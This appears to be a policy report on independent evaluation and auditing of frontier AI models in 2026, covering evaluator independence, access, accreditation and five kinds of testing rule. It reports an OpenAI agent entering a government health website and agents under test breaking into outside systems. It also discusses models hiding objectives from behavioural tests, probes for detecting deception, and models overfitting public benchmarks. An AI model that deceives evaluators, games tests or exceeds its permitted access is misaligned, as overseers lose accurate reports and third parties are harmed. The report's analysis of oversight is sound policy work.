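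In the one-page White House accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A company could keep the promise while choosing its own evaluator and having it examine only a narrow question.

Australia announced on 10 November that it would go further and make independent evaluation compulsory. The announcement followed the discovery that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the announcement contained no draft law. The government still has to decide which companies to cover, how much access evaluators will get and how large the penalties will be.

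NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law requires outside evaluation and that the EU only recommends it. Article 55 does not require an outside evaluator, but the code requires one for companies that sign it, apart from the two exceptions. Illinois's audits may also be an exception to NPR's statement, depending on whether "evaluation" includes checking a company's procedures.

### Can behavioural tests show what the rules ask for?

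In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments increasingly want evidence that tests of a model's outputs cannot provide. Such tests can show that a model has a capability, or measure its bias on a defined set of tasks, but they cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives. A model hiding one during testing can give exactly the same answers as a model without one.

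The researchers compiled 21 laws, guidelines, voluntary codes and company frameworks, including the vetoed SB 1047. For each one, they recorded what developers should produce, what must be true of the model for that to be meaningful, what evidence counts, and how much access a checker would need. They ranked access on five levels, from seeing only a model's outputs to the privileged access of a state authority. They then compared the access each instrument seemed to depend on with what organisations such as METR and Apollo Research usually got in 2024 and 2025. They call the difference the "audit gap".

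Three of the 21 entries (SB 53, SB 1047 and the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems) received a red rating, meaning that checkers lack the access they would need. The text gives four red ratings but appears to count SB 1047 twice. Sixteen entries, including Article 55 and the Code of Practice, were amber, meaning that deeper access under controlled conditions could close the gap. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and a questionnaire for companies, received a partly green rating. It mostly measures defined properties such as robustness and bias, so outsiders can repeat its tests. A United Nations resolution received no rating.

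The ratings are less systematic than the definitions suggest. Article 55 and SB 53 are both listed as giving access to outputs and documents, yet one is amber and the other red. Several instruments that assume only access to outputs are amber, although checkers already have that access and the stated rule would make them green. The colours seem to depend largely on what Seth and Sankarapu think each law implies about hidden properties. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, which they can do without proving that their models have no hidden objectives.

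The study also has factual weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original texts. SB 53 was one of the four, but they still wrongly state that it has no civil penalties.

The logical point holds despite these problems. An official who reads "we found no sign of deception" as "the model does not deceive" has drawn a conclusion that the test cannot support. Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws separate claims that behavioural tests can support from claims about hidden properties, and that developers let outsiders gather internal evidence for the second kind. In their pilot, a verifier would use linear probes, switch off parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. The verifier would work in a secure computing environment that keeps the model's weights sealed.

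The researchers cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such a probe would still be hard to use if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, it would catch about 97 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. The researchers also concede that secure environments cannot yet run the full set of methods on the largest models. Internal evidence may therefore help investigators decide where to look, but they cannot yet use it to certify that a leading model is free of hidden objectives.

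### Government institutes and private evaluators

Most government institutes need a developer's permission to test its models, even though they don't need its fees. The UK AI Security Institute tested more than 30 advanced models in 2024 and 2025, usually with access only to their outputs. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release. Fladgate calls this a first for a major model. A parliamentary committee has called for the institute to be established in statute, which could give it a right to test models without an invitation. The EU's AI Office already has such a right.

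Most private evaluators are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, but its funding has grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and it was not paid for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

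Besides money, access and personal ties can influence evaluators. METR disclosed that it gets access to unreleased models, and to companies' products without paying for all the computing, and that this encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research centre with some developers' employees, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. METR has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Few people have the skills to evaluate these models, so a rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave hardly anyone to do it.

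Apollo Research is in a similar position. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it usually works from a model's outputs and supporting documents. It has also worked with OpenAI on ways to reduce deceptive behaviour. Such work gives an evaluator knowledge that is hard to get otherwise, but if Apollo later tested a model trained with those methods, it would partly be judging its own work.

Commercial firms can grow faster. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for work in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Large consultancies have far more staff, but they have more business with the companies they check. In September Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, and give them access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pays for the work, and another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's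 products to businesses under a partnership. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

Developers could also test one another. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Each has the expertise and a commercial reason to find the other's faults. But they would use the ordinary customer interface, so they would see less than embedded evaluators do, and the tests would come after release.

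### Who should pay?

A test result can still be useful when the developer pays the evaluator. Vendors of cryptographic modules also pay their testing laboratories, but officials review the evidence. Most countries have no equivalent reviewer for AI evaluations, so an evaluator could soften its report to avoid losing its next contract, and no official would notice.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that financial independence must include freedom from that fear. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, expects evaluators without government oversight to start "rubber-stamping" results to keep their clients. The incentive he describes is real, though his view is unsurprising because Fathom has campaigned for government-licensed verifiers.

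Anthropic acknowledges the problem with its arrangement and says that, in the long term, the money should come from pooled or government sources. Pooling would help most if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator. If companies paid into a shared fund but each still hired whichever firm it liked, a critical firm could lose all its work. METR and other nonprofits are discussing with Anthropic a pilot of parts of embedded evaluation, which the nonprofits would fund themselves. This would remove the fee, but access would still depend on the developer's consent.

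### Access, time and the freedom to publish

An evaluator that funds its own work can still depend on the developer for everything else. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than agreed and a fifth of the period the EU's code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says companies can almost dictate the terms because they have all the bargaining power.

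The public knows that SecureBio had four days for its test because SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, which also covers conflicts of interest. Readers can then see that the test was rushed and put less trust in a finding of no problems. Such disclosure is voluntary, and Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, while others appear only in a few lines of the developer's system card. If a contract lets the developer block publication, the published reports are a biased sample. For example, if ten evaluators test a model and the developer suppresses the three reports that found serious faults, the public sees seven clean results and no sign that the others exist. Seth and Sankarapu's pilot would prevent this by requiring the verifier to publish whether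 or not it could reproduce the developer's evidence. Dangerous details would still have to stay private, so evaluators need a right to publish their conclusions more than a right to publish everything.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on a developer's employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and a spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that he worried OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors".

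OpenAI disputed that description, CNBC reported. The company said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It also pointed to its existing work with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. In November it agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company.

Both accounts can be partly true, because an employee who gives an evaluator useful information may also break a confidentiality policy. Nobody outside has published the evidence needed to settle what happened. A contract between developer and evaluator could reduce such disputes by stating which employees may talk to the evaluator, what they may share, and whom to ask when they are unsure. The law gives limited help. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers to the authorities or to particular people within the company,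 but not those who report them to a private evaluator.

### Who checks the checkers?

Accreditation would let a buyer or regulator tell a competent evaluator from one that is only cheap. The EU's code describes the qualifications an outside evaluator needs but lets each signatory judge whether an evaluator has them. A proposal from interface, a policy institute, would have the AI Office accredit evaluators instead, taking that decision away from the company being evaluated.

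California has begun to build something similar with SB 813 and AB 1405. Bills in Nigeria and Kenya would each have a regulator accredit AI auditors, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). That study finds that countries have mostly borrowed independent checks from fields such as financial supervision and data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, requires banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A reviewer who is an expert in protecting a bank's data may know nothing about assessing whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon.

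An accreditor can verify that an evaluator has secure computers, trained staff and no financial interest in the result. To confirm that the evaluator measures models correctly, the accreditor would also need a positive control, which is a model with a known weakness that the evaluator should find. California's agency has until 2028 to develop its procedures. The industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may certify auditors sooner, in which case developers would help decide who is qualified to audit them.

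## Which tests, if any, should be written into rules?

Lawmakers who want developers to test their models can choose among five kinds of rule. They can specify benchmarks and passing scores, require red-teaming by any method, set procedures and reporting requirements, leave the tests to accredited evaluators, or require a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough. The choice determines who decides what counts as safe, and a model that passes under one rule can fail under another.

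### Naming benchmarks and pass marks

When a rule names a test, everyone knows in advance what a model must do. A developer can run the test before applying for approval, and an official with no training in machine learning can check the result. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring countries' AI rules, gives its highest mark for specificity to safety standards with detailed technical requirements.

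Lawmakers have mostly avoided naming tests. The closest American example is an executive order of June 2026, which, according to Taylor, uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to define a "covered frontier model". The score determines which models fall under a voluntary government review. This is easier to defend than using a score to decide which models are safe, because a score that is too high leads only to an unnecessary review.

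*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) objects that a model could win approval by scoring well on a saturated or badly designed test, even if its abilities and risks were quite different from what the score implies. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that regulators avoid prescriptive rules because the field changes so fast that such rules would soon be obsolete. A suitable benchmark may also not exist. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) notes that even a new test of advanced reasoning can miss the safety and societal risks that matter for compliance.

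*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that as soon as anyone uses a benchmark's scores for compliance or purchasing, the scores have to reflect the intended safety properties, even if no law names the benchmark.

### Red-teaming and "security theater"

A rule that requires red-teaming but not a particular method leaves testers free to adapt to each model. Article 55 of the EU AI Act takes this approach, as did a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. In a survey of people at leading AI laboratories, 98% at least somewhat agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models.

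That survey appears in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which argues that using red-teaming to answer every safety concern "verges on security theater", a show of protection that reassures people more than it protects them. The paper examines six exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and several models at the DEF CON hacker conference. It also covers 104 research papers and the public comments NIST received on the subject.

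All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and only three produced published examples of the findings. Members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Two other exercises lasted six or seven months. Developers could call all of these exercises red-teaming. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that almost nobody would accept, such as leaks of private data.

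This evidence shows more clearly that red-teaming was vague than that it was theatre. In all six cases, the testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, though the cases came from public reports, which may not be typical. Releasing a model after repairing it can also be reasonable. But developers often said so little about their repairs that outsiders could not tell whether the repairs had worked. Feffer and colleagues therefore proposed that every report state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer repaired, and what other tests the model went through.

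Practice has changed only partly since then. Competitions now produce hundreds of thousands of attacks, and the EU's code sets conditions for testers' time and access. But Kaur found that developers still rarely publish exact numbers for both trials and successes. In October 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's registry of AI auditors, warned that companies may still test for show, to reassure the public (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

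Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when they run an assessment only to satisfy a law. Both can be right. A law that requires only "red-teaming" sets a very low minimum, while one that also required the four items in the 2024 proposal would at least let readers recognise a token exercise.

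### Fixing procedures and reports

California's SB 53 lets developers choose their tests but requires them to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Because companies have much of the expertise, they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. Lawmakers can then learn which practices work before requiring any of them.

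The weakness of disclosure is that a company can report a bad result and release the model anyway. Verification also requires people with the necessary skill and access. Singer and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and should go beyond SB 53.

### Leaving the tests to accredited evaluators

In November 2026 California's government proposed going further, with the state setting baseline standards and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed evaluators would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. They could then replace an outdated benchmark without waiting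 for the legislature. The proposal is not binding, and the legislature would have to pass a law to carry it out.

Several federal proposals also rely on outside evaluators. Senator Maria Cantwell wants NIST to write the standards, with government and independent experts doing the testing (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and report imminent dangers within 72 hours (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

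Critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent enough. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her that they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's experts suggested that the state could revoke the licences of evaluators that lack independence or expertise, and that officials could assign evaluators to companies.

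Assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping around but would not make the evaluators more capable. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, his bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a covered model, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but they could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model because the agency had too few staff to review it in time.

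### Asking for a safety argument

Under the fifth kind of rule, the developer writes a structured argument, often called a safety case, that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. A reviewer then decides whether the evidence supports the argument. Test results are part of that evidence, along with facts such as who can use the model and how the developer monitors it. An imperfect benchmark is still useful because it can support a limited claim without having to prove that the whole system is safe.

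Developers already add safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, test those safeguards, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. A rule would have to give that final judgement to someone other than the developer.

A well-written argument can make weak evidence look convincing, and the reviewer mostly sees evidence that the developer selected. The argument also cannot be more reliable than its measurements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. Of the five kinds of rule, this one probably requires the most skill from officials.

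### One model under five rules

Suppose a chat assistant breaks the safety rules in 2% of its answers on a public benchmark and 6% on a held-out benchmark that covers the same harms, with 1,000 prompts in each. A red team also got the assistant to help a simulated stalker find a victim's home. The developer has fixed this fault, and the red team could not reproduce it.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
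|---|---|---|
| At most 3% violations on the public benchmark | Pass | Only the 2% counts |
| Red-teaming by any method | Pass | The exercise took place |
| Fixed procedure and full report | Pass, if the developer publishes everything | The rule sets no limit on harm |
| Accredited evaluator chooses the tests | Probably no approval yet | The evaluator would investigate the 6% and test the repair |
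| Safety argument | Not yet accepted | The developer has not explained the 6% |

The margin of error on the public score is about 0.9 points, so the assistant passes the first rule even allowing for chance. If the legislature had named the held-out benchmark instead, the same assistant would have had twice the permitted violation rate. The gap between the scores is 4 points, plus or minus 1.7, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the developer trained the assistant on the public prompts or the held-out prompts are harder. To find out which, an evaluator could run both sets on an older model that finished training before the public prompts appeared. A similar gap in the older model would suggest that the held-out prompts are probably harder.

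The second rule gives the developer a reason to hire a weak red team. A team that found nothing would satisfy the rule just as well, and the developer would have no embarrassing result to explain.

The third rule works only if it covers every test the developer ran. Otherwise, the developer could publish the 2% figure and leave out the 6% one. Even with a complete report, each customer still has to decide whether the assistant is safe enough.

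An accredited evaluator would want to know whether the repair removed the weakness or only blocked the conversations the red team had used. Deciding this takes judgement, so one evaluator might approve the assistant after a week and another might refuse.

The developer might still have a good safety argument. If a filter in the finished product stopped five out of six violations, customers would see a violation rate of about 1%. But that argument would fail if the evaluator had already switched the filter on for the held-out test.

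### Public or held-out tests

Taylor wants NIST's testing centre to publish a "public tier" of evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. The public tier would first cover defence against biological threats, child safety, and ways to trace the origin of synthetic material. If outsiders can repeat a measurement, they don't have to trust the institution that made it. This matters to him because Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded body, which would leave the measuring to institutions with a stake in the result.

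His best example comes from mathematics. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems and produced proofs that anyone can download and check by computer within minutes. Publishing the checker's rules does no harm, because a model can pass only by producing a valid proof. But a safety benchmark contains a sample of questions, and a model can learn to answer those without becoming safer in general.

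Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on the known questions than on new ones of the same kind. Scale builds private tests, so it benefits from this argument, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified supports it. In two of Taylor's starting areas, biological threats and child safety, publishing some questions could also cause harm.

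Most of what Taylor wants is possible even if the test questions stay secret. The owner of a test can publish the definition of the property being measured, the rubric, the harness, some sample questions and every score, and can release old questions after replacing them. Outsiders still could not rerun the current test or find its faulty questions.

### How early should lawmakers act?

Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench a bad policy, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks.

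Weak tests tend to stay in use even when no law requires them. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) argues that developers have little reason to retire a benchmark that makes their models look good, and that changing it disrupts comparisons with older scores. Naming a benchmark in a statute would make it still harder to replace. Thresholds can also become outdated quickly. Two OpenAI models from 2026 scored 7.8% and 62.7% on the same ARC-AGI-3 harness, so a 50% threshold might have seemed remote when a legislature began debating it and been outdated by the time it voted.

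Waiting also has risks. Legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The EU postponed its requirements for many high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Meanwhile, AI agents being tested broke into the systems of outside organisations.

Private schemes also provide tests in the absence of a law. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution launched an assessment that can test chatbots for correct answers and toxic language, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. A law passed later may therefore have to compete with commercial tests that buyers already use.

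Lawmakers can require companies to report incidents, keep logs and give evaluators access before setting pass marks for tests. A useless reporting duty would waste some of the companies' work, but a wrong pass mark could lead officials to approve dangerous models. California's experts recommend several measures that would be useful even if every current benchmark were invalid, such as cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and making large developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models. If lawmakers also want to name tests, they can let an agency keep the list and have each entry expire after a year or two unless the agency renews it.

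### Whose harms count?

A rule can cover only the harms its writers thought to include. In March 2026, eighteen civil rights and civil society groups made this point about AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They supported the effort to make evaluation more consistent but wanted the guidance to cover discrimination explicitly.

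The alliance had tried out the draft on language models that recommend homes to buyers. It looked for racial bias and for steering, which means guiding people of different races toward different neighbourhoods. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. A team could carry out every later step well and still miss discrimination.

Steering is hard to detect with an ordinary safety benchmark because each recommendation may look harmless. Evaluators can see it only by sending the same request on behalf of buyers of different races and comparing the answers. The groups therefore want evaluations in fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for disparate treatment, which they define as different outputs for identical inputs, and for disparate impact, which means unequal outcomes. They also want separate results for each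 legally protected group.

An average failure rate can easily hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. If a model fails 1% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 11% of the time for the rest, its overall failure rate is 2%. A benchmark with 1,000 prompts would contain only about 100 for the smaller group, and the margin of error on the 11% would be about 6 percentage points. Evaluators would need many more prompts to report reliable results for every group.

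The alliance's trial also supports using more than automated scores. People who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance warned that the test would break if a provider withdrew the AI model used as the grader.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, so adding these requests would not in itself oblige anyone to follow them. Any guidance on choosing objectives affects which harms evaluators find, which is a reason to include civil rights rules even though some may feel that a general guide to benchmarks is the wrong place for them. Housing discrimination is also easier to define than many harms in safety benchmarks, because the law already prohibits it.

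*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recommends that regulators create forums where the people affected can debate and contest evaluations. It favours repeated tests designed for a particular place and use. These would probably reveal more about an AI housing assistant in one city than a national benchmark would, but a buyer could not easily compare the results with those from another city. A regulator could require a small common test everywhere and let local bodies add their own.

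### Do costly tests protect the largest companies?

AI Central, an opinion newsletter, argues that the White House accord of September 2026 favours the six companies that signed it. The accord says its measures may later make sense as law. The signatories already have safety teams and outside evaluators, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to start paying for them.

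Testing can be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is 0.08% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 8% for one that earns $5 million. These figures give only a rough idea of the burden, because an incident investigation differs from a routine evaluation.

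Size thresholds answer part of the charge. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposed rules would cover a developer only if its models are very large and it has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 after objections. But a small company can still build a dangerous model, and a threshold based on a model's abilities would need a reliable benchmark. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, so it could benefit the company even though it exempts many competitors.

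Open-weight developers have a further difficulty because they cannot guarantee that a model's refusals and filters will stay in place once people can download it. Passing a safeguard test would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves after release. If evaluators instead tested open models without safeguards, a capable one might fail where an equally capable closed model passed. This would help companies that sell access to closed models, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk. Regulators should justify the stricter treatment with evidence of uplift, since a model that gives little help to a would-be attacker needs fewer safeguards.

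Public money is a better way to help small developers than easier tests. California's experts propose a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Companies would pay slightly more for each audit, but smaller teams could get the computing power to test their own models.
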